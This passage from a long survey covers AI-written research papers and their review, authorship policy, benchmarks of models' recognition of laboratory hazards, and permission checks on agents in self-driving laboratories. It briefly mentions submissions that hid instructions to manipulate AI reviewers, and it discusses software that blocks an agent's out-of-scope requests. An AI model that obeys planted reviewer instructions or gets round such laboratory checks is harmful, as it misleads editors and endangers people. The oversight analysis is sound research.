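The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had promised to do regardless of the result, because researchers had not yet agreed on standards for publishing fully automated work. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, the last step at which they could have rejected the paper, but said they would very likely have accepted it.

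The paper reported that a new training method had failed to improve how neural networks generalise, which suited a workshop on negative results. The team's researchers also reviewed all three papers as if for the main conference and would have accepted none. Among other mistakes, the system credited the LSTM, a well-known type of network, to Goodfellow in 2016 instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997.

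### What one acceptance is worth

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. At a 70% rate, three ordinary papers would average about two acceptances, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. One acceptance from three hand-picked papers therefore does not show that the system wrote better than the average workshop author, although three papers are too few to show that it wrote worse. The result does establish that an AI system could write a paper that reviewers at a modest venue found acceptable, even when they knew that some submissions were AI-written, and this was new in early 2025.

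Acceptance at the top conferences also depends partly on chance. NeurIPS, another of the three leading conferences, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Lu and colleagues cite figures from the 2021 experiment showing that one committee of human reviewers accepted 17% of the papers that the other rejected.

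Suppose a system writes only papers that deserve rejection, and each has a 17% chance of being accepted anyway. The chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or 84%, with ten submissions and 98% with twenty. Truly bad papers would have a smaller chance, since the 17% figure also covers many papers that were nearly good enough. A developer could announce the one acceptance and never mention the rest. This is p-hacking with whole papers in place of statistical tests, and generating the papers costs little. Lu and colleagues limited this problem by agreeing on three submissions beforehand and reporting all three, but because the papers were filtered before submission, one in three still overstates the system's success rate.

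Another system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. The main proceedings have a higher standard for acceptance than a workshop, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

Agents4Science, held online on 22 October 2025, required an AI system as the main author of every paper and also used AI reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three language models scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

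| Reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The models agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.48. Gemini's scores were the furthest from the human ones. The organisers used a fixed threshold instead of only ranking the papers, so a reviewer that raised every score by the same amount could affect which papers passed. A paper with a 6 from Gemini could reach the threshold with a 3 from each of the other two models.

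The table also suggests that the human experts were not impressed. No score can exceed 6, so if nearly all of Gemini's errors were scores that were too high, the experts gave these 79 papers an average of about 3.3 or less. The papers had needed a 4.0 from the models to reach the experts. The experts read none of the other 174 papers, so we don't know how many good ones the models rejected.

The AI reviews were most useful for finding contradictions within a paper. One reviewer noticed that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. All three objected to a medical paper that named different genes as its main result in different places. The AI reviewers were less reliable at judging merit. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected its authors of showing only their positive results. LLM reviewers also sometimes recommend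 accepting a fabricated paper after noting faults that should have led them to reject it.

The conference used a program to search the web for every reference. The program failed to find one or more references in 142 of the 253 papers (56%). A failed search does not prove that a reference is invented, but many human co-authors also complained of invented references, as well as faulty code and overclaiming. Two papers contained attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers, for example with hidden instructions, and the organisers rejected both. The FabScore audit later showed that some accepted papers also had unsound results.

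Authors also had to declare how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the data and writing. AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work involved more human guidance. They may be right, but 14.9% is about seven papers, compared with the eleven expected if these papers had been accepted at the same rate as the rest, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage hardly differed, at 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances.

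### Reviewers who had spent months on the same question

An ordinary reviewer has a few hours for a paper and may not know the topic well. To get better-informed judges, Kirgis and colleagues found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public. An agent received the central question of each paper, and the paper's own authors then reviewed what the agent wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Because the papers were not public, the agent could not have found the answer online or in its training data, and few people could be better qualified to judge its attempt.

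One question was whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to design an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data differ so much from the old that the predictions become much less accurate. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees and more for computing. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

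| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of computing on graphics processors, and the human authors found the agents' early ideas similar to their own. But both agents then stopped exploring too soon. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no signal inside the model could do better and spent the rest of its time on a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed that paper, called the argument "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The community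 of 936 agents made the same mistake with most of its null results.

Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviewers had already raised many of the human experts' objections. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance through fifteen rounds of revision. But the serious objections were mixed with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. It is unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

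The logs contained no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. These papers failed mainly because of poor scientific judgment.

Two papers are a very small sample, and there were only five runs: two pilots, the two main runs and a repeat of the accuracy-alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach because they had answered the questions themselves. The agents had to submit something even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they set up the test and read the logs.

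Even so, scores of 1 and 2 are not close to acceptance, and both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit. But the result may not hold for newer agents. On the 15 problems of *Into the Unknown*, Opus 4.8 was far behind GPT-6 Astra. A larger study could also ask outside experts to grade the agents' papers and the human originals without knowing which was which. That would show how much knowing the author had affected the reviewers' scores.

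### Who can be an author

Medical journals widely follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors not to list or cite AI as an author. Authors must disclose in both the cover letter and the paper which AI tool they used and what they used it for. Reviewers must not upload a manuscript to an AI system that cannot guarantee confidentiality unless the authors explicitly permit it.

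The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, has opposed AI authorship since February 2023. COPE (2023) reasons that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for the work, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The human authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including the parts a tool produced.

Machine-learning conferences have been more willing to experiment. In November 2025, Bianchi and colleagues described bans on AI co-authors and LLM reviewers as the general rule at journals and conferences. Yet ICLR had allowed the workshop experiment on condition that the papers were withdrawn, and AAAI, another large AI conference, tried AI reviews for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes the AAAI trial.

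*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026), a review in *Frontiers in Genetics*, gives the fullest defence of the ban on AI authors. Resnik and colleagues argue that to be morally responsible for an outcome, someone must have caused it, have had a duty to act otherwise, and be a moral agent, which means understanding that duty and being motivated by it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a shop, for example, the child caused the damage, but the moral responsibility lies with the parent who should have been watching. Resnik and colleagues see too little evidence that current AI agents are moral agents in this sense. Authors also have to consent to publication, which in their view only a moral agent can do.

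This argument depends on contested ideas about understanding and consciousness, as they acknowledge. COPE's version is easier to defend because it relies on practical facts. An agent has no career to lose, whatever it understands. If a person's data turn out to be false, a university can investigate them, and a journal can demand an explanation that their career may depend on.

The strongest case for listing agents starts from how people already behave. The philosopher Neil Levy points out that ICMJE requires every author to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and that many human authors are not. In a large medical trial, the statistician may not understand the biology, the biologist may not be able to check the statistics, and perhaps nobody can vouch for the whole. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, concludes that journals have three choices:

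- They can drop accountability and credit anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution, which would probably make some AI systems authors.
- They can enforce the rule as written, which would exclude AI along with a great many people.
- They can hold each author accountable only for his or her own part.

Levy considers the last option the least disruptive, and it still excludes AI, because an agent cannot take responsibility even for its own part of the work. The argument therefore weakens the case for ICMJE's wording more than the case for the ban.

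If an agent did nearly all the work on a project but cannot be an author, and the human did too little to qualify, the paper has no author. Resnik and colleagues reply that people should contribute more, preferably from the start, or at least by auditing the data or reproducing an experiment. Such a paper needs an audit, so the authorship rule would lead to a check that might otherwise not happen, even if people did it only to qualify as authors.

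A detailed disclosure tells readers who did the work just as well as naming the agent would. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper on the ICML conference's site, proposes a separate form of credit for each of four levels of AI contribution, from tool to autonomous discoverer. Resnik and colleagues would give each agent a tracking number, like the serial number of a microscope, so that others could find every paper affected by a faulty agent. They would also hold people responsible for an agent's misconduct. United States rules already cover reckless conduct, and Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to publish an agent's research without reviewing its output.

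### Reviewers' time and the incentive to stay silent

Disclosure rules depend on authors reporting their own AI use, even though doing so may count against them. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two studies of manuscripts submitted to medical journals, in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors reported using AI. The true figure is probably much higher. ICMJE warns editors that authors may not disclose AI use even when asked. Authors who expect a sceptical reviewer to mark down an AI-written paper have a reason not to disclose, and they are unlikely to be caught.

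Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a checklist like theirs, with a separate answer for each stage of the research. This would be more informative than a statement that the authors "used AI", since help with grammar and an unsupervised data analysis carry very different risks. But authors at Agents4Science had no reason to hide their use of AI, because the conference required them to use it. At other venues, the authors who relied most on AI would have the most to lose by disclosing it.

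Logs and code are harder to fake than a tick on a form. If journals required them only for AI-written papers, as Luo and colleagues suggest, authors would have one more reason not to admit that AI wrote their paper. It would be better to require logs and code for all computational papers.

Someone still has to read the logs. Nine people worked on the log analysis for the shadow evaluation, which covered a handful of runs, whereas NeurIPS does not even expect its reviewers to verify every line of a paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* likewise reports that verifying its system's output takes a lot of time. Journals could store the logs and open them only when a reviewer has a specific doubt.

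Rerunning the code before review would save reviewers from reading papers whose numbers can't be reproduced. Most of the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed had failed the integrity check, so a reliable automatic version could shorten the review queue considerably. But fully rerunning a paper like those in the shadow evaluation would take hundreds of hours of computing, too much for a conference with thousands of submissions. A rerun also would not have stopped either of the two rejected papers. One agent had written a single script that reproduced all its results, so a rerun would have confirmed them even though the experiment was badly chosen.

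AI reviewers could reduce the load in a different way, by deciding which papers people read. Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer that combines five AI reviews into one decision. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on papers that should get in and papers that should not.) The errors were very different:

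| | Automated Reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a paper the conference rejected | 52% | 17% |
| Rejects a paper the conference accepted | 17% | 52% |

Suppose 320 of 1,000 submissions deserve acceptance. The Automated Reviewer would pass 0.83 × 320, or about 266, of the good papers and 0.52 × 680, or about 354, of the others. People would have 620 papers to read instead of 1,000, and the conference would lose 54 good ones. That loss may be tolerable for a first filter if authors can appeal. The program would be unfit as a final judge, because the conference should reject more than half of the papers it accepted.

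A conference can limit submissions without reading them. In the earlier example, submitting three papers instead of twenty lowers the chance of getting at least one weak paper accepted by luck from 98% to 43%. A limit would also protect against denominator gaming, the subject of *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026). If a conference accepts a fixed 25% of submissions, someone who submits 1,000 worthless papers creates 250 extra places, most of which go to other weak papers that would otherwise have been rejected. Fixing the number of places instead would remove this incentive, but reviewers would still have to deal with the extra papers.

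Limits on papers per author would inconvenience a few productive groups, and cheats could submit under other people's names. But limits would be easier to enforce than disclosure, because an editor can count papers without knowing how anyone wrote them. They also give the ban on AI authors a practical use, since without it anyone could evade the limit by creating a new agent for every paper.

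## Tests of whether models recognise laboratory hazards

When an AI agent writes instructions for a robot or a student, somebody has to spot the dangers before the work starts, because peer review begins only after the experiment is over. Two benchmarks published in early 2026, LabSafety Bench and LABSHIELD, measure how well models do this. On both, models were much better at picking a safe answer from a list than at finding the dangers on their own. The scores are already out of date, since neither set of results covers the stronger agents of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

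### A bottle of agar in the microwave

LabSafety Bench, which Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026, has 765 multiple-choice questions that follow US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules. It also has 404 written scenarios with 3,128 open-ended tasks. In some tasks the model must identify the hazards in a scenario, and in others it must predict what would happen if somebody did a particular unsafe thing.

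Here is an invented example of the kind of scenario a model might face. A student wants to melt agar, a jelly for growing bacteria. She screws the cap tightly onto a glass bottle of it and heats the bottle in a microwave for three minutes. She then picks it up with bare hands and swirls it. A complete answer would name at least three hazards:

- Steam cannot escape through the closed cap, so the bottle may burst and throw out hot glass.
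- The liquid may be hotter than its boiling point without bubbling, and then boil over violently when she swirls it.
- The glass is hot enough to burn her hands.

The answer "The bottle will be hot, so she should wear gloves" is correct, but it covers only the last and least serious of the three. A grader who expected all three would score it 33%. A question about consequences might be what happens if she swirls the bottle immediately. The answer "She could burn herself" is true but leaves out the mechanism, and without that she wouldn't know to let the bottle stand first.

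A multiple-choice version is much easier because an option such as "loosen the cap before heating" draws attention to the cap, so the model only has to recognise good advice.

None of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored above 70% on identifying hazards, and the models did much better on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. Giving them reference documents sometimes made their performance worse, possibly because general safety texts draw attention to standard precautions, such as gloves and goggles, and away from the unusual detail that makes a particular bottle of chemicals dangerous. The models' errors can't be due only to missing facts if supplying those facts doesn't reliably help.

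### Hazards that a robot has to see

A written scenario tells the model that the cap is closed, but a robot has to see it. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on scenes from a real laboratory, filmed by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The scenes cover 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, from picking up a single object to moving around the laboratory. GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, wrote many of the candidate tasks from examples by human experts.

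Each model answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In the open-ended part, it had to list the unsafe factors in a scene, say what kind of accident they could cause, and plan what the robot should do. In the agar scene, the closed cap would be an unsafe factor and the build-up of pressure would be the hazard. The right plan depends on how severe the danger is. The robot may carry on with a harmless task, but it should check or correct itself when the risk is low, stop and alert a person when the risk is moderate, and refuse the task when the risk is high.

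The table shows a selection of the results, in per cent. People with training in the field took the same test.

| | Multiple choice | Open safety score | Unsafe factors found | Listed factors that were right | High-risk scenes underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.0 | 87.3 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 70.4 | 41.8 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 67.5 | 44.3 | 22.9 |
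| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2 | 51.2 | 54.9 | 42.9 | 26.5 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 69.0 | 42.4 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 28.6 |

(The last column covers both moderate and high risk, the two levels at which the robot should stop.)

Some of the failures were visual. Attention maps showed that the models concentrated on solid, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware, which in a chemistry laboratory often holds the dangerous liquid. Two inexpensive changes helped. Sharper images made models better at recognising hazard symbols and glassware, and close-up views from the wrist cameras were more useful for judging hazards than distant ones. Building a model specifically for robots did not help much. The best of the three that Sun and colleagues tested had an open safety score of 36.6%.

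### What the 32-point drop measures

Sun and colleagues report that scores drop by an average of "32.0%" from multiple choice to the open tasks. This figure must be in percentage points, because the average across the 26 models in their detailed results falls from 70.8% to 38.8%, a relative fall of 45%. Two of these models scored almost zero on every measure of planning, perhaps because they did not answer in a usable form. Without those two, the average drop is still 30 points.

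The two scores measure different things, however. The multiple-choice score is simply the share of correct answers. The open safety score is the average of ten measures, and four of them penalise a model for listing hazards that the human annotators did not list. One of the four is the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A is the set of factors the model listed and B is the set the annotators listed. Suppose the annotators listed three unsafe factors and the model listed six, including two of the three. The two lists share two factors and contain seven different ones altogether, so J is 2/7, or 29%, although the model found two thirds of the dangers.

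GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors, but more than half of the factors it listed were not on the annotators' list. If we leave out the four measures that penalise extra hazards, its average rises from 53.7% to 68.1%, only eight points below its multiple-choice score. GPT-4o's average rises only to 51.6%, because it missed most of the hazards. A good part of the drop from the multiple-choice score for GPT-5.2, the best model, therefore comes from warning too much. This is also a fault, since people start to ignore a robot that keeps raising false alarms, but it is a different fault from missing a hazard such as a closed cap.

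The human results suggest that the format does not fully explain the models' lower scores. People lost only about five points between the two parts of the test, and on the six measures that do not penalise extra hazards they averaged 88%, 20 points more than GPT-5.2. They may have had an advantage, since they had training in the field and the reference answers were written by people.

An LLM judge, GPT-4o, also made the models' plans look better than they were. When it rated how workable each plan was within the safety rules, GPT-5.2 scored 86.6% and humans 88.4%, so anyone relying on this rating alone would have concluded that GPT-5.2 plans about as safely as a trained person. When the judge compared the plans with those of experts, GPT-5.2 scored 50.0% and humans 85.4%. The 50.0% probably understates how safe GPT-5.2's plans are, because a safe plan can differ from the experts' plan.

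### Dangerous scenes that models underestimated

The last column of the table matters most for accidents. A model that mistakes a moderate risk for a low one will check its work and carry on when it should stop and call somebody. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the models but still underestimated the risk in 23% of the dangerous scenes, about four times the human rate. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 70 such scenes, so its true rate could be ten percentage points higher or lower.

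o3 had the highest multiple-choice score of any model in the detailed results but underestimated almost half of the dangerous scenes. Sun and colleagues name it, along with Gemini 3 Pro, as evidence that models which reason step by step judge risks more accurately. That fits Gemini 3 Pro, but o3 did worse here than GPT-4o, which has no such reasoning.

GPT-5.2, released about a year and a half after GPT-4o, found more than twice as large a share of the unsafe factors. But it underestimated the danger in about three more of the dangerous scenes, a difference that could easily be chance. Newer models have probably improved further at naming hazards, but these results don't show whether they have also improved at judging how serious a hazard is, so it would be worth repeating the test on them.

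### Knowing about a hazard and mentioning it

A model that says nothing about the closed cap may not know that sealed bottles burst. It may also know this perfectly well and not bring it up, because the request was for a recipe. A tester could separate these cases by asking in three ways:

1. "Write instructions for melting agar in a microwave." A safe answer includes loosening the cap, though nobody mentioned safety.
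2. "What are the hazards in this procedure?" The model now knows that safety is the subject but has to find the hazards itself.
3. "Is it dangerous to microwave a bottle with the cap screwed on?" The question contains the hazard, as a multiple-choice question often does.

A model that fails the third version lacks the knowledge and needs training or a good reference. A model that passes the third but fails the first has the knowledge but doesn't use it, and a standing instruction to check for hazards might be enough. The open tasks in LabSafety Bench correspond to the second version, so even they may overstate how many hazards a model would mention unprompted while working on another task.

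Sun and colleagues found some evidence that safety reminders affect how models behave. When they removed the explicit safety rules from the instructions to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both models did substantially worse on the safety measures. The models still had the same knowledge, so part of their safe behaviour depended on being told to be safe.

People, too, can know about a hazard and still ignore it. *一场实验室事故，彻底改变了我的科研态度* (冯, 2026) retells an essay from *Science* by Yang Ruijie, a doctoral student in Canada. As a master's student in China, Yang was hurrying to get data for a Monday meeting. She knew that a high-pressure reactor has to cool completely before anyone opens it, and would have answered a multiple-choice question about it correctly, but she thought the wait was a waste of time and forced the lid open. Hot, corrosive acid shot out and burned the neck and collarbone of a colleague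 several metres away.

Refusing a request is a separate skill, and it is aimed more at deliberate misuse than at accidents. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang and Tyrin, 2026) tested whether models would help synthesise harmless compounds, controlled substances and designer drugs. The models' behaviour varied substantially with the kind of target, the amount of reasoning and how the request represented the molecule. A molecule is equally dangerous whether a chemist writes it as a name or as a string of symbols, so a model whose caution depends on the notation is reacting partly to the wording. A model could also refuse to help make any illegal drug and still give a student unsafe advice, such as to microwave a sealed bottle.

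### From a score to an accident

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will make about ten errors over 1,000 steps, and how much this matters depends on which steps go wrong. If all ten errors spoil a sample, the laboratory loses some material. Another agent might get 99.8% right and make only two errors, but if one of them is opening a hot reactor, that agent is far more dangerous despite its better score.

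An average hides this because it counts every error equally. One improvement is to break the results down. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *SciRisk-Bench* that earlier safety tests for scientific AI covered several disciplines but did not specify the kinds of risk clearly enough. They sort their test by ten kinds of risk and 31 subdisciplines, and use it on general models and models built for science. This breakdown can show where a model is weak, but it still doesn't give extra weight to errors that could kill someone.

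Rare errors also need large tests. If a model faces n dangerous cases and misses none, the highest error rate p that is still plausible (at the usual 95% level) solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. To show that a model misses fewer than one severe hazard in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 severe cases and a perfect score. LABSHIELD's 70 or so could at best show that the rate is below about 4%.

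It's also hard to convert a score into an accident rate, because testers choose scenes that are much more dangerous than ordinary work. Suppose one in 1,000 of a laboratory's tasks is dangerous, and the model underestimates the danger in 22.9% of those, as Gemini 3 Pro did. It will then misjudge a dangerous task about once in 4,400 tasks, or once every seven months at the A-Lab's 2023 pace of 21 experiments a day. At the human rate of 5.5%, this would happen about once every two and a half years. The one in 1,000 is a guess, and the rate of misjudgements changes in proportion to it. A model may also make the same mistake every time it is given the same procedure, so a laboratory that repeats one bad protocol could have several close calls in a week.

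Most of these misjudgments would hurt nobody. The lid might be locked while the reactor is hot, a technician might notice the mistake, or the room might be empty. *Molecular LLM Agents* treats laboratory safety as a property of the software, hardware, materials, people and procedures together. It also warns that an error in the first step, such as a wrong property for a molecule, can carry through synthesis planning into the robot's actions. A hazard test covers only the model's part in this. A reactor that opens while hot is dangerous however well the model scores, though a mediocre score may be tolerable in a laboratory that handles only food colouring.

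### The accident record

There are few, if any, public records of accidents in self-driving laboratories, and apparently no documented injuries resulting from a language model's decision. This is mildly reassuring because Sisson reports that robots already run experiments around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy, and a serious explosion would have been hard to hide.

But there is too little data to show that these laboratories are safer than ordinary ones. If a laboratory had made 2,455 samples without an injury, the number over which the A-Lab counted its jams and spills, the true rate could still be as high as one injury in about 820 samples, by the same formula as before. Many of the robots also follow fixed programs or optimisation rules, so we can learn little from their record about agents that write their own procedures.

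科学网's *厦门一高校实验室突发火灾* (2026) reports that equipment in an energy-storage laboratory at a university in Xiamen caught fire on 18 July. Nobody was hurt, and investigators were still looking for the cause four days later. Firefighters put the fire out after confirming that the room contained no chemicals that react with water. Ruling out that hazard depended on somebody knowing what was in the room. In a laboratory where an agent orders and moves the materials, firefighters might have to rely on the agent's inventory for that information.

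Automation could reduce injuries even if agents make as many mistakes as people, because fewer people stand near the equipment. Yang's colleague was burned because she was working a few metres from the reactor. But if nobody is in the room to smell smoke, a small fault may have longer to grow.

The public learned of Yang's accident only because she wrote about it years later. Accidents and near misses in automated laboratories may be just as hidden from the public, but records of them should be easier to collect, since the equipment can log every halt and the commands that led to it. If operators published those logs along with the hours the equipment ran, outsiders could calculate accident rates and check whether they are lower in laboratories whose models score well on hazard tests.

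## Limits built into self-driving laboratories

A laboratory's designers can also limit the harm a model's mistake could do by having the agent only request actions, each of which other software, the equipment or a person then allows or blocks. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the University of Toronto that worked on a real instrument this way, once for more than eight hours without a message from a researcher.

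### From a request to a measurement

The instrument separates the substances in a liquid sample and then weighs their molecules. Each measurement, called an injection, uses a tiny amount of liquid from one well, a small container on a plastic plate. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, could not control the instrument directly. A campaign of measurements worked like this:

1. A researcher tells the agent what to find out. The agent drafts limits for the campaign: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument settings, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells it may use.
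2. The researcher approves or rejects the draft, and separately switches on the agent's permission to act.
3. The agent requests an injection. Software on the laboratory's server compares the request with the approved limits and checks that nobody has pressed the emergency stop.
4. A database service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the researcher's project, and opens a record for the measurement.
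5. Software on the instrument's own computer checks that the instrument is free, the queue has room and the settings are on an approved list. Only then does it queue the run.
6. When the result arrives, a background program saves the file and wakes the agent, which analyses the data and chooses the next well.

If a check fails, the agent receives an error message with the reason. The agent cannot approve its own campaign, delete records or change its run log. The researcher approves the campaign once and does not have to approve each injection.

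### What the software refused

Liu and colleagues tried the system on a known reaction that turns p-toluidine into a dye. The agent proposed testing six oxidants, the chemicals that drive the reaction, each in four amounts. Four controls brought the total to 28 wells. Chemists reviewed the plan and people prepared the plate by hand, so the agent decided only what to measure and how to interpret the results.

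The agent obtained usable data from 26 wells and flagged the other two as probable failed transfers. The largest amount of potassium permanganate produced the most dye, about 30% of the theoretical maximum. No other oxidant produced more than about 8% of that amount. The instrument maker's software identified the same best condition from the same data, and a separately made sample of the dye confirmed the product's identity. The longest period without a message from a researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

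The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet given the agent permission to act | 1 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

Only one of these refusals was about the agent's authority. The agent asked for an injection too early, and after the refusal it posted the request for the researcher to review. The other 11 prevented duplicate work or clashes over the instrument, as a good booking system would. All 12 came in the first 52 minutes. None of the requests was dangerous, so the campaign shows that the checks stop ordinary mistakes, but not whether they would stop an agent trying to get around them.

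The researcher made the only change that bypassed the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new maximum went straight into the campaign record. This did no harm, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But a temperature limit stored the same way would be just as easy to raise without a review.

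Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. It blocks new requests but lets a running injection finish, which is fine for a seven-minute measurement but would not be for an overheating reactor.

Liu and colleagues also replayed the data in 23 simulated campaigns to test the agent's choice of wells when it could not measure them all. The agent found the best well in every campaign that allowed at least eight injections, usually on about the seventh injection. A random order would take 14.5 injections on average. In the one simulated campaign with enough injections for all 28 wells, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well on the 21st injection. If this pattern holds, setting the limit too high can waste time even when it is safe.

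### What Safe-SDL proposes

The Toronto checks establish whether a request is within the approved limits, but not whether the experiment is dangerous. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a design published in February by researchers at several Chinese institutions, would check for physical and chemical danger too. It has three main parts:

- Operating limits are conditions that must always hold, such as a maximum pressure or a ban on mixing two chemicals. Engineers write them in a form that a computer can check.
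- A checking procedure comes before every action. The software reserves the equipment, reads the sensors and simulates the action on a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory that sensor data keep up to date. It acts only if the simulation stays within the limits, and afterwards checks that the real result matches.
- A control barrier function is a rule in the equipment's controller that corrects commands as the equipment approaches a limit.

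For a heater, the barrier function could be h = T_max − T, the gap between the highest allowed temperature and the current one. The controller must keep this gap from closing too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −γh, which means dT/dt ≤ γ(T_max − T)

Suppose the limit is 30 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. The controller then allows heating by 1 °C per minute at 20 °C and by 0.1 °C per minute at 29 °C. If the agent requests 5 °C per minute at 20 °C, the controller limits heating to 1 °C per minute. The guarantee depends on the controller being able to slow the temperature rise, and switching off a heater does not stop a reaction that produces its own heat.

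*Safe-SDL* reports no experiments of its own. It describes one case on a platform called UniLabOS, in which an agent issued a command to add a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicted that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, so the software rejected the command and the agent switched to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* calls the case documented but does not name the reaction, and it leaves results from real deployments to future versions. The case is therefore more useful as an explanation of the design than as evidence that it works.

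A team at Google has tested some of these ideas in VERID, a system that draws on *Safe-SDL* and simulates every block of commands before a robot carries it out (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*). When an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough, the simulator rejected the command because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was only 71.2 mm long. The agent used seven tips instead. But the simulator did not model the dye that clung to the inside of those tips, and the tips later added about 41% too much dye to the samples. The agent found the cause only through further experiments.

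| Part of the design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Limits on space and volume, checked by simulation | Worked in VERID with food dye and water |
| Rules against dangerous mixtures | Part of VERID, but not tested on reactive chemicals |
| Simulation of runaway heating | One case, described in *Safe-SDL* |
| Barrier functions | Established control theory, but no laboratory test in *Safe-SDL* |

*Safe-SDL* also proposes autonomy levels from 0 to 5, separate from King's scale. A laboratory would move from constant human monitoring (level 2) to independent work within set limits (level 3) after enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds. Hundreds are too few for dangerous work, because by the 3/n formula used for hazard tests, 300 operations without an incident show only that the rate is probably below 1%. At the A-Lab's 2023 pace of 21 experiments a day, a 1% rate would mean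 an incident about every five days.

### Hot ether in a closed vessel

Suppose an agent wants to speed up a reaction in diethyl ether, a common solvent that boils at about 35 °C, and asks to heat it to 90 °C in a closed vessel. The vapour cannot escape, so the pressure rises. A standard formula estimates by how much:

ln(P/P₀) = (ΔH/R)(1/T₀ − 1/T)

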